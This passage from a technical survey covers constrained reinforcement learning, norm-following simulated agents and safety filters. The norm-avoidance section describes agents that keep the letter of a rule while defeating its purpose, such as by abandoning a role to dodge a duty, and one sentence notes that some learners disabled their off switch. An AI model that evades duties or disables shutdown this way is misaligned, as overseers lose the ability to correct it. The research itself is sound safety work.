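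If the constraint threshold is zero and costs are never negative, the policy can never fall below the threshold, so the Lagrange multiplier can never decrease. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the gradients grow in proportion to the multiplier, which can make training unstable if the policy takes a long time to become safe.

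### Fixed penalties

A fixed penalty is the Lagrangian method with the multiplier held constant. For the two routes, any penalty below 200 makes the robot always take A, and any penalty above 200 makes it always take B. Achiam and colleagues saw a similar jump when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot violated the safety constraint heavily, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

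Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that engineers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They show that in some problems no fixed penalty gives the right answer. One example is minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals the limit. With a penalty of c · sin x, any c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the limit, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, which is needlessly strict. At c = 1 these two points tie, and neither is the solution.

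Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it takes repeated training. In one experiment, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and a search for the right penalty took seven training runs. In another, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. None of the 20 penalties tried came within a percentage point of this target. The Lagrangian method reached it with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid of values. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target.

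Ramirez and colleagues also object that a penalty obscures the requirement. Raising a permitted crash rate from 1% to 2% is a visible decision, but lowering a penalty from 250 to 150 looks like routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit preferences with no clear limit, and that the Lagrangian method can oscillate or fail to converge. On the cosine example, it needed damped multiplier updates. They reply that using a fixed penalty involves the same difficult training problem and adds the problem of choosing the penalty.

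### Limiting each update

The Lagrangian method requires only the final policy to meet the budget, whereas *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, is designed to keep every policy during training within it. The algorithm collects experience with the current policy and uses it to estimate how a small change would affect return and cost. It then picks the change with the highest estimated return, provided that the estimated cost is within budget and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the old one is at most δ. The divergence limit keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the data. If no change within that limit meets the budget, the algorithm makes an update aimed only at reducing cost.

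Achiam and colleagues prove that after an exact update of this kind

J_C(new policy) ≤ β + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest amount, in any state, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected cost compared with the old policy's. This has the same form as the bound that Jun and Joa proved for filtered policies, and it is just as loose.

The method did much better in experiments than this bound guarantees. On simulated robots, CPO brought the constraint cost almost directly to the limit and held it there. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit in the end but often overshot or undershot it along the way. With the Lagrangian method, the four-legged robot roughly met its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented such violations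 for a simpler robot, but its reward was much lower.

CPO's estimates contain errors, so Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin. They increase each step's cost by a learned model's estimate of the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed time. This also gives the policy a signal before a violation occurs. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) cautions that the extra updates CPO needs to recover from violations do not always work well in practice.

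### When a plan stops being optimal

In an ordinary MDP, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal at every state the plan reaches. In 1996, Moshe Haviv published an example in which a constraint breaks this property. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses the example and proposes a fix.

A process starts in state x. Half the time it enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state y, where the planner has a choice. Action a leads to a region where the process earns $10 per step, and action b leads to one where it earns $20 per step but spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

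At x, the planner has to choose a, because b would bring the expected share to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. If the process had started at y, b would have been the best choice, because 10% is within the limit and b earns twice as much. A planner that plans afresh at y with the original budget therefore switches to b. It meets the limit each time it plans, but its behaviour breaks the limit when measured from x.

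Chong and colleagues restore consistency by changing the budget at y. The region without rewards accounts for 10 of the 12.5 percentage points. The other 2.5 must cover the half of cases that reach y, so the limit there is 2.5 / 0.5 = 5%, which only a meets. They prove that the original plan is optimal at every state it can reach if the budget there is adjusted this way.

The adjustment can also produce very loose budgets. In a second example, a person may win a lottery and wants to limit the risk of going broke. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give it numbers:

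| | Satisfaction | Risk of going broke |
|---|---|---|
| Win (10%), squander | 50 | 100% |
| Win (10%), save | 30 | 5% |
| Lose (90%), squander | 20 | 40% |
| Lose (90%), save | 10 | 20% |

The person accepts a total risk of 30%. Saving after a loss uses 0.9 × 20% = 18 points. Dividing the remaining 12 points by the 10% chance of winning gives a limit of 120% after a win, which no plan can exceed. The best plan is therefore to save after a loss but squander the winnings and go broke after a win. Its total risk is 28%, and its average satisfaction is 14, compared with 12 for saving in both cases. Chow and Pavone report saving in both cases as the solution, but the reckless plan also meets the risk limit under their own figures. A robot that rarely enters a crowded area could similarly stay within its collision budget while driving dangerously there.

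Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold on every possible path. This rules out squandering, but it makes the original example impossible to solve, because nobody can prevent the process from entering the region with 20% bad states. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only the regions that a decision can affect. In Haviv's example, the planner would then choose b at the start and at y.

### Carrying the budget along

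Step-by-step planning works again if the remaining budget is part of the state. Chow and Pavone call this quantity the *risk-to-go*. For an ordinary expected cost without discounting, the value of state s with budget β satisfies

V(s, β) = max over a and β′ of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, β′(s′)) ]

subject to C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · β′(s′) ≤ β

At each step, the planner chooses an action and assigns a budget, β′(s′), to every state that might follow. The immediate cost plus the average of the assigned budgets must not exceed the present budget. In Haviv's example, the planner has a budget of 12.5% at x. It must assign 20% to the region without rewards, which leaves 5% for y. When the process reaches y, the planner uses this 5% and chooses a, as planned.

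*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) extends this approach to learned policies. The policy takes the current budget as an input and outputs an action and the budget for the next step, so an operator can change the permitted risk without retraining. At each step, the best choice is either a single action or a mixture of two. In the two-route example, a budget of 1% is halfway between B's risk of 0 and A's risk of 2%, so the best choice is again to flip a fair coin between the routes. After the flip, the budget is 2% if the coin selects A and 0 if it selects B.

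The method converged in experiments on simulated driving and a simulated spoken-dialogue system, but its update provably lacks the property that guarantees convergence in ordinary value iteration.

Tracking the budget makes the plan consistent but no stricter. The lottery winner still squanders the money, and the budget is explicitly set at 120%.

### Limits that hold at every moment

A car can't run on the petrol it uses on average. If a trip takes 5 or 15 litres with equal probability, it meets a budget of 10 litres in expectation and strands the driver half the time. A trip that uses 12 litres before a petrol station adds 5 has a net use of only 7 litres, but the car with a 10-litre tank never reaches the station. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study *anytime constraints*, which rule out both trips:

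P( c₁ + … + c_k ≤ β for every step k ) = 1

Here c_k is the cost of step k, and refuelling counts as a negative cost. A policy that satisfies a budget on expected cost can violate this condition by any amount. Lowering that budget until the policy is safe can make the policy arbitrarily worse than necessary.

The solution is again to expand the state, this time with the cost so far. An action is permitted only if its highest possible cost would keep the total within the budget. This check covers a single step, so it may let a car with 3 litres left enter a road where the next station is 4 litres away. The car would then run out of permitted actions on that road, which gives the route a value of minus infinity, so the planner avoids it. Like a shield's winning region, this method rules out actions that lead to a dead end later, but it does so as part of the search for the best plan.

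The drawback is that the problem is NP-hard, as McMahan and Zhu prove, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard. Their method is fast when costs take few distinct values. For many other problems, it can efficiently find a policy that earns at least as much as the best strict policy but may slightly exceed the budget.

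Other methods track the cost so far and reduce the reward when that cost exceeds the budget. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that an infinite penalty keeps every path within the budget, while a large enough finite penalty guarantees only that the policy stays within it on average. Because infinite penalties are awkward for learning, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a bounded penalty instead, making it possible to limit both the lost reward and the violations during learning.

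An anytime constraint limits the cost accumulated so far. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) instead limits the expected cost still to come. This limit applies after every history that can occur, and it can differ from state to state. A 30% limit after a lottery win forbids squandering the winnings, however unlikely the win was. In the two-route example, applying a 1% limit at the start of route A as well rules out that route, so the robot takes B and earns 6.

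The best policy under such limits may need memory. Suppose two equally likely starting states lead to the same junction, where one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The first starting state allows no future cost, and the second allows a cost of 1. A policy based only on the current state can never take that action, but one that also keeps track of the starting state can take it whenever it started in the second state, which is half the time.

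Gan and Mandal prove that finding even a nearly optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, but they give a polynomial-time algorithm for policies with memory. The algorithm works out which combinations of future reward and cost are achievable from each state, then picks a target combination and updates it after every step. Its shortfall from the best reward and its constraint violations can both be made as small as required.

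### Wrong estimates and changed conditions

These guarantees depend on the costs and probabilities in the model. If the model gives A a 1% crash risk instead of the true 2%, the robot takes A on every trip and crashes twice as often as the budget allows. This error is easy to make, since 100 trips on A have a 13% chance of passing without a crash. Ramirez and colleagues add that a constraint satisfied on training data may be violated on new data, though they note that penalties have the same problem.

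Conditions can also change after training. If rain doubles A's risk to 4%, choosing by fair coin leads to a crash on 2% of trips. In a *robust* CMDP, the policy must meet its constraint under every model in a set of plausible ones, and maximise the worst-case return over that set. If the set includes the rainy road, the robot takes A on only a quarter of trips.

Robustness makes planning harder because the worst-case model for the reward may differ from the worst-case model for the constraint. The Lagrangian method works in an ordinary CMDP because some penalty weight on the constraint gives the penalized problem the same optimal value as the constrained one. A robust CMDP may have no such weight. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) shows that even when the right weight exists, the method can get stuck on a poor policy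 because the reward and constraint gradients conflict. It proposes an alternative that follows only one of the two gradients at a time.

Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, found that the policy may also need to remember its remaining budget. In their example, an agent must collect at least one safety point. It first passes through one of two states, one giving a reward point and the other a safety point, and then chooses which kind to collect next. An agent with memory picks whichever it lacks and always finishes with one of each, but an agent without memory has to choose at random. If the chance of each first state can be anywhere between 40% and 60%, the agent without memory must choose safety at least 60% of the time, and its worst-case reward is then at most 0.8.

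Their algorithm adds the remaining budget to the state and solves a small linear program at each step. The number of samples it needs grows in proportion to

|S| · |A| · H⁵ / ε²

apart from logarithmic factors, for two of the three kinds of model error they study. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps, and ε is the permitted error in both return and constraint. This is the first such guarantee for robust CMDPs that doesn't assume access to an ideal optimiser. In a simulated river with six islands, the algorithm stayed within its limit and reached the same return as two earlier methods, but faster. On a larger random problem, it met the limit most of the time. The state space grows exponentially with the number of constraints, and the guarantee covers only models in the chosen set.

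A CMDP includes no check on the policy's actions once the policy is in operation, but engineers can add a separate component that checks them. Achiam and colleagues cite an earlier design for automated driving in which a neural network learns what the car should aim for, and a planner that is not learned chooses the trajectory and enforces safety.

The planning problem then has to include that component. Suppose a filter prevents nine in ten crashes on route A without reducing earnings. A robot whose planner models the filter takes A on every trip, earns 10 and crashes on 0.2% of trips, well within the 1% budget. A robot whose planner still assumes a 2% risk keeps choosing its route by coin toss and earns 8. If the filter fails, the first robot crashes on 2% of trips and the second on 1%.

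## Conditional duties in simulated agents

The budgets in the previous section apply from the first step, but a conditional duty, such as calling a doctor if a patient collapses, begins only when something triggers it. The planner must then carry out the duty itself, possibly over many steps, so a planner that didn't foresee it may start in the wrong place.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents deliberately built not to foresee their duties. The agents live on a simulated grid with apple orchards and a river. Each apple adds 1 point and each action subtracts 0.01. Dirt builds up in the river, and the dirtier it gets, the more slowly the apples grow back. Every agent has a visible role, such as cleaner or farmer. The agents learn the group's norms by watching one another, then plan with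 the norms they believe in.

### Two planning modes

An obligation in this system has three parts: a precondition that triggers it, a postcondition that discharges it, and a deadline τ. For the cleaner's duty, these are:

- **Precondition:** more than 30% of the river is dirty, and the agent is a cleaner
- **Postcondition:** the agent has cleaned the river
- **Deadline:** τ = 20 steps

The agent violates the obligation if the precondition holds at some step and the postcondition doesn't come true within the next 20.

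A prohibition consists of a set of actions and an effect that those actions must not have. For example, an agent may not move onto a cell that contains apples and lies in someone else's territory. A single step is enough to tell whether an agent has broken a prohibition.

Most of the time the agents use *reward-oriented planning*, which solves the usual value equation but subtracts a penalty for any broken prohibitions from each step's reward. Obligations do not appear in this equation. Once an obligation's precondition holds, the agent switches to *obligation-oriented planning*, which aims to make the postcondition true for a reward of 1. Actions and broken prohibitions still reduce the reward, but apples no longer add to it. If several obligations are active, the agent handles them in the order they began.

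Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan split the problem because duties that extend over time make it hard to comply with every norm at once. The planner can penalize a broken prohibition at the step that breaks it, but the penalty for a missed obligation depends on when the obligation began, so the planner would need a countdown in its state. A 20-step countdown, plus a value for "no duty", multiplies the number of states by 21, and three such countdowns multiply it by 9,261. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that any prohibition can be rewritten as an obligation and vice versa, so the important difference for planning is whether a single step is enough to show that a norm was broken.

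### What the split could cost

Suppose a cleaner is picking apples 25 steps from the river when the dirt passes 30%. It switches modes at once and takes the shortest path, but arrives 5 steps after the deadline. A planner with a countdown in its state could have stayed within 20 steps of the river as the dirt built up, or cleaned the river earlier. As with the vehicle that started braking 30 m from an obstacle, the response is correct but begins too late. Handling duties in order can also cause missed deadlines, because one duty's time can run out while the agent completes another.

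The reward-oriented planner might still clean early, since its model includes the effect of dirt on apple growth. But it plans only 20 steps ahead, and with a discount factor of 0.9, an apple 20 steps away is worth about 0.12 points.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compared groups that followed all five norms with groups that followed none. The groups with norms collected more apples in total, and far fewer of their orchards dried up. Duties can therefore be useful even to agents that don't foresee them, although this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the three obligations from those of the two prohibitions. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not measure the effect of ignoring future obligations, which would require a comparison with a planner that accounts for them.

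Farmers had a duty to pay cleaners in apples and had to run after them to do so. After 300 steps, a newcomer watching the farmers was on average only 40% confident that this duty existed, probably because the farmers found it so hard to fulfil. Foresight might have helped, since a farmer that expected the payment could have stayed near the cleaner.

In another experiment, agents were unsure of the norms and chose a new set to follow every 10 steps. If an agent was partway through a duty that the new set left out, it abandoned the duty and went back to picking apples. Over several generations, the population lost all of its original obligations, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think these abandoned duties may have contributed.

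### Duties that follow a violation

Some duties, called *contrary-to-duty obligations*, begin only when an agent breaks another norm. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that must keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it isn't full, must place an order. These obligations matter to planners because a policy designed only for full compliance may include no sensible response to a failure.

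The same paper checks such a duty in a grid world. The agent ought to reach a checkpoint with a probability of at least 0.7. If it slips north instead, it ought to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6 and try again. The researchers forced the agent north and verified that the duty to return held there. This shows what the agent ought to do after a slip, but not whether its earlier choices took that duty into account.

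### Learning to stay out of a conflict

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, starts from a *normative supervisor*, a program that uses a theorem prover to identify actions the norms forbid and removes them from the agent's options. An agent trained without the supervisor can run into the delivery robot's problem, as in Neufeld's example of a self-driving car that has to turn back at a private road. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, puts the private road at the end of a one-way street. The car can then neither continue nor reverse legally, so it is in a *normative deadlock*, a state in which every action breaks a norm.

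*Norm-guided reinforcement learning* uses the supervisor during training to assign penalties. The learner keeps one set of Q-values for its task and another for the norms, in which each forbidden action scores −1. In one version, it narrows its options to the actions with the best norm score, then picks the one with the best task score. The size of the penalty doesn't matter in that version, because no gain on the task can outweigh it.

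Neufeld tested this on a small version of the computer game Pac-Man, with a single ghost. The norms forbid Pac-Man to eat the ghost, which would earn 200 points. Over 1,000 test games, the results were:

| Trained with norms? | Supervisor on in the test? | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
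| Yes | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Adding the supervisor reduced the score of an agent that had never trained with the norms to almost nothing, but it did not lower the score of an agent that had trained with them. This difference is a direct measurement of an anticipation failure. Training alone did not ensure compliance, because without the supervisor the trained agent still ate a ghost about once every seven games.

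The effect was much weaker in a larger maze with two ghosts. Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts per 1,000 games with only the supervisor, 34 with only norm-guided training and 21 with both, and the average scores hardly differed. Neufeld suggests that the agent without norm-guided training sometimes got trapped between two ghosts and had to eat one, while the agent with this training learned to avoid some of these traps. The version that always puts norms before the task failed completely in this maze because Pac-Man stayed at the starting position, where he could not break any norm.

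A learner avoids a deadlock only if the deadlock lowers its norm score. If every action at the end of the one-way street scores −1, entering the street also gets a negative norm score, so the learner takes a route without violations.

However, the theorem prover settles conflicts by priority. If the ban on entering the private road outranks the ban on reversing, reversing counts as compliant and scores 0, so the norm score does not discourage the learner from entering the street. Neufeld therefore suggests punishing every action in a conflict that the agent brought about, with smaller penalties for less serious violations. If reversing scored −1 and entering the private road −2, the learner would avoid the street, but would reverse if it ended up there anyway.

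The difficulty is deciding which conflicts to punish. In Neufeld's example, a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital does not deserve a penalty. Punishing a self-driving car in that situation could teach it to refuse sick passengers. Neufeld leaves open how to distinguish conflicts that an agent caused from those outside its control.

The 2022 method also had trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose an agent must do *a*, and if it doesn't, it must do *b*. Because the agent can take only one action at a time, the theorem prover derives from the duty to do *a* that *b* and any third action, *c*, are both forbidden. Both receive the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to prefer *b*. Neufeld's 2024 paper proposes *violation counting*, which bases the penalty on the number of norms an action breaks, so that *b* is penalized for breaking one norm and *c*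 for breaking two.

### Tracking duties in the state

Counting violations at the present step is not enough for a duty with a deadline. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) turn each norm into an automaton, like those used to build shields, and add the automaton's state to the agent's state. They subtract reward for each violation, so Q-learning can carry the penalty for a missed duty back to the choices that led to it.

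The simulated agent is a merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. In one test, the merchant must reach the market by sunset or lose 50 points, and it learns to take a shorter, less profitable route. The duty applies from the moment the merchant leaves home, so this test shows that the agent can plan for a deadline, but not that it can foresee a trigger.

One test used a "pacifist" merchant that loses 5 points if it enters an area with bandits. If bandits attack, it must hand over its goods or lose 120 points. The map forces it through one dangerous area, but it can avoid a second by giving up some resources. The trained merchant handed over its goods in the first area and avoided the second. The duty to hand over goods, a contrary-to-duty obligation, also makes breaking the original rule less attractive, because a merchant that enters the second area can expect to lose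 either its goods or 120 points.

The automaton has to reset after each violation for this to work. Otherwise, the merchant would already incur the penalty for entering dangerous areas on its unavoidable visit to the first one, and it would have no reason to avoid the second. The researchers chose the penalties by trial and error. Their follow-up, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), treats each norm as a separate objective and calculates the weights, with formal guarantees on minimising violations.

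An earlier version of the technique rewarded compliance instead of punishing violations. But an agent complies with "if *A*, do *B*" whenever *A* is false, so it collected the reward at every step when the duty did not apply. In experiments, agents went round in circles to collect more of it. Neufeld and colleagues use a small example to show that adjusting the reward may not help. A merchant can obey a ban on cutting wood, cut it anyway, or waste time among bandits while collecting the reward for compliance. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward must be above 103.1 per step for obeying to beat cutting wood, and below 60.0 for obeying to beat wasting time, so no reward meets both conditions. Penalties for violations avoid this problem because an idle step earns nothing.

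### Norm avoidance

An agent that foresees a duty can prepare for it or arrange for it not to apply, much as some learners in an earlier section disabled their off switch. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies a form of such arranging called *norm avoidance*, in which an agent obeys the wording of a norm while defeating its purpose. A person does this by adopting a dog during a COVID-19 lockdown in order to be allowed outside. In a version of Pac-Man that forbids eating ghosts except in self-defence against an orange one, the player can seek out orange ghosts and eat them for the points.

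In the thesis, a norm is *defeated* when an exception to it applies. An agent that then acts against the norm is guilty of norm avoidance unless it has one of two excuses:

- Something other than the agent caused the exception, and no route to the agent's goal complies with the norm.
- The agent caused the exception while pursuing another goal by fully compliant means, and it could not have reached that goal in a compliant way without causing the exception.

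As written, the formal definition requires both conditions, but the thesis's test cases accept either.

To apply this definition, a learning agent must determine whether it caused the exception. Alcaraz adds Q-values that estimate whether each norm will be defeated. The agent counts as responsible if it chose an action that made defeat more likely than another available action would have. For example, a tram may be allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is late. It is responsible for the exception if it waited at a stop on purpose, but not if it could not avoid the delay.

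Alcaraz proposes three methods, each of which ranks several aims and considers a lower one only to break ties:

- **Lex** first minimises violations, then minimises the use of exceptions that the agent caused, and then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two aims before reward: reaching as many goals as possible, and doing so by the most compliant route.
- **Lex-O** uses the same order as Lex-C, but excuses an exception that the agent caused while pursuing another goal by compliant means.

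Alcaraz compared these methods with a policy that only maximises reward, in six small environments:

| Situation | Desired behaviour | Methods that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked, and there is no detour | Use the pavement | All four |
| The same, with a detour | Take the detour | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| An energy manager may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its optimal amount from a shared pool | Use the optimal amount and buy nothing | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
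| The same, but it can leave energy for its neighbours | Share, then buy | Lex-O |
| A tram may speed only if it is late | Leave on time | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
| The same, at a busy stop | Wait for passengers, obey the speed limit and shorten the next stop | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |

Lex-O succeeded in all six, Lex-C in five, Lex in four and the reward-maximising policy in one. These results show that the methods can work as Alcaraz designed them to, but not how often norm avoidance would occur without them. In three of its five failures, the reward-maximising policy broke the norm without using an exception. A better comparison would be a learner that avoids violations but has no protection against norm avoidance. The environments are also tiny and deterministic, and some of the desired outcomes are debatable. Alcaraz notes that anyone who objects to the energy manager buying power after sharing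 can use Lex-C instead.

Lex-C and Lex-O need a designer to specify which states count as goals. None of the methods covers agents that work together by creating exceptions for each other. According to Alcaraz, no existing method is guaranteed to prevent norm avoidance.

### A clean river or no cleaner

The cleaner's duty can illustrate the difference between avoiding a harm and avoiding only the trigger of a duty. This illustration is constructed and is not one of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's experiments. Suppose a cleaner can give up its role, and its options have these costs in lost apples:

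| Plan | Apples lost | Duty triggered? | State of the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the duty, then clean | 6 | Yes | Over 30% dirty for a while |
| Clean early | 3 | No | Never over 30% dirty |
| Give up the role of cleaner | 1 | No | Over 30% dirty and getting worse |

A planner that doesn't foresee the duty waits and loses 6 apples. A planner that foresees it cleans early if it can't change roles, which is better for both the agent and the river. But if it can change roles, it stops being a cleaner and lets the river get dirtier.

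If the agent that waits meets its deadline, none of these plans breaks the norm, so a penalty for violations doesn't affect the choice. A penalty each time the duty is triggered doesn't help either, because it ranks cleaning early and leaving the role equally. Alcaraz's test for responsibility would detect the change of role only if the designer had treated it as an exception to the norm. If being a cleaner is just part of the precondition, the duty never begins, so there is no duty for the change of role to defeat.

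The designer could instead penalize the dirt itself. With a penalty of 5 apples for letting the river become more than 30% dirty, the agent loses 11 apples by waiting, 6 by giving up the role, and still only 3 by cleaning early. The agent now cleans early, because changing its role has no effect on the dirt. The designer needs a way to measure the harm and a penalty of more than 2 apples. If the designer can't measure the harm, they could prevent agents from changing their own roles, though this blocks only one way of avoiding the duty.

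## Training experiments with the filter switched on and off

Neufeld trained Pac-Man agents with and without norms, then tested each with the supervisor on and off. Research on safety filters uses the same kind of experiment. With the filter on, a policy that has learned to be safe can look the same as one that relies on the filter for safety.

### What each comparison measures

In the full design, researchers train policies with the filter alone, with an intervention penalty alone, with both, and with neither. They then test each policy with the filter on and off. When the filter is off during training, the penalty applies to actions that the filter would have changed, or to actual violations.

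The eight results allow four useful comparisons:

- With the filter on, compare a policy that trained with it to one that didn't. The gap reflects the cost of failing to anticipate the filter, although some of it may arise because a filter makes the task easier to learn.
- Take one policy that trained with the filter, and test it with the filter on and off. The drop in performance is its dependence.
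- With the filter off, compare filter-trained policies with and without the penalty. The gap shows how much of the constraint the policy learned from the penalty.
- With the filter off, compare penalty-trained policies with and without a filter in training. The gap shows what the filter adds to the policy itself, apart from keeping training safe.

A large enough penalty should keep the policy from depending on the rule. If the braking vehicle's penalty for each intervention outweighs the time it loses by braking early, the policy learns to brake by itself. The rule then never fires, and the vehicle behaves the same whether the rule is on or off.

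### CBF-RL

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea with a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without touching obstacles or walls. The policy sets the robot's velocity directly, and a control barrier function filter limits how fast the robot may approach the nearest obstacle. At a distance h from that obstacle, the maximum approach speed is αh, where α is a filter setting.

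The penalty is

r = min(∇h · v_p + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v_p − v_s‖² / σ²) − 1

where v_p is the velocity that the policy proposes, v_s is the velocity after filtering, and σ is 0.5. The first term is zero for a safe proposal, and otherwise equals minus the excess approach speed. The rest is zero if the filter changes nothing and falls towards −1 as the correction grows. In this task, the researchers multiplied the whole penalty by 100.

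Suppose α is 1 per second and the robot is 1 m from an obstacle, so it may approach at up to 1 m/s. A proposal of 1.1 m/s incurs a penalty of about 14 points, and a proposal of 2 m/s about 198. The filter reduces both to 1 m/s, so the robot moves identically and earns the same task reward. The penalty is therefore the only training signal that the 2 m/s proposal was much worse.

Yang and colleagues tested the policies in 1,000 random environments:

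| Trained with | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

The two filter-trained policies perform almost identically with the filter on. When the filter is off, the one trained without a penalty loses 60 percentage points and does worse than the policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty.

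When the trained policy runs without a filter, most of the improvement comes from the penalty. Adding the filter to penalty training raised success from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference of 8 environments in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The filter also sped up learning and prevented violations during training. It may make the policy more robust too. When the researchers added random noise to the robot's movement, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded 91.7% of the time without a filter, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with only the penalty. However, the researchers give only one success rate per method and don't report how much it varies between training runs.

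Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy trained with both has internalised the safety constraint. But removing the filter raises its failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, so it has internalised the constraint only partly.

The policy that trained with neither is also a weak baseline, because the task reward subtracts 1 point for a collision but gives 20 for one step at full speed towards the goal. The researchers tested the policies trained without a filter only with the filter off, so the experiment measures dependence on the filter but not how much worse a policy performs when it fails to anticipate one.

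Yang and colleagues also trained policies for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, and ran them without a filter. On an obstacle course, the robot slowed down and steered around obstacles even when its operator's commands would have made it walk into them. For stairs, the barrier function was the distance between the moving foot and the next riser. The robot climbed stairs with risers up to 0.3 m high, while a policy trained without the barrier terms caught its feet on the risers and stumbled. That policy also lacked a new reward for lifting the feet and a penalty on foot forces, so the barrier terms may not account for the whole improvement. Yang and colleagues give no success rates for these trials.

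### Spacecraft docking

Dependence on the filter had already appeared in a larger experiment three years earlier. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training method. They tested each agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

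In the main task, a simulated spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from another and must come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter enforces a speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft approaches, and is about 0.4 m/s at 100 m. One kind of filter switches to a backup controller at the last moment, and another makes the smallest correction that keeps the spacecraft safe. Each kind has a version that uses a safe set defined in advance and a version that simulates the backup controller instead.

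For the two-dimensional task and the PPO algorithm, the shares of successful dockings were:

| Filter | Trained without filter, tested with it | Trained and tested with filter | Trained with filter, tested without | Same, with a penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, predefined set | 60% | 85% | 83% | 89% |
| Backup, simulated | 73% | 92% | 34% | 46% |
| Smallest correction, predefined set | 61% | 96% | 23% | 80% |
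| Smallest correction, simulated | 49% | 96% | 19% | 77% |

The first two columns of results contain the comparison missing from *CBF-RL*. When tested with the filter on, agents that had trained with it docked more often than agents that had trained without it, by 19 to 47 percentage points. This is consistent with an anticipation failure, but the agents trained without a filter had also learned the task poorly, docking in only 20% to 47% of runs when tested without one.

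Agents trained with three of the filters docked much less often when the filter was removed. The first filter seems to be an exception, since its agents docked almost as often without it. But a docking counts as a success even if the spacecraft broke the speed limit on the way. Without the filter, these agents exceeded the limit on an average of 155 steps in runs of about 230, so they had not learned to obey it.

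Adding a penalty during training reduced those violations from 155 per run to about one. But with the smallest-correction filters, agents trained with a penalty still broke the limit on more than 150 steps per run when the filter was off. The penalty for each intervention was only 0.001, against a reward of 1 for docking. With the filter on, these agents triggered about 200 interventions per run, for a total penalty of 0.2, so they could keep relying on the filter and lose little reward.

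Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always risks dependence, and that the random seed determines whether it develops. Part of their evidence is the wide spread of results without the filter. In the case where success drops from 92% to 34%, the standard deviation is 0.47. But any yes-or-no result with an average of 34% has that standard deviation, whether every agent docks a third of the time or a third of the agents always dock. Success rates for individual agents would be better evidence.

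Other results show how much chance affects docking rates. Agents trained with a penalty for violations and no filter docked in 68%, 69%, 76% and 93% of unfiltered runs in the four sets of two-dimensional experiments. A difference of 10 or 20 points between filter types may therefore mean little, but the drops of more than 50 points are harder to explain by chance.

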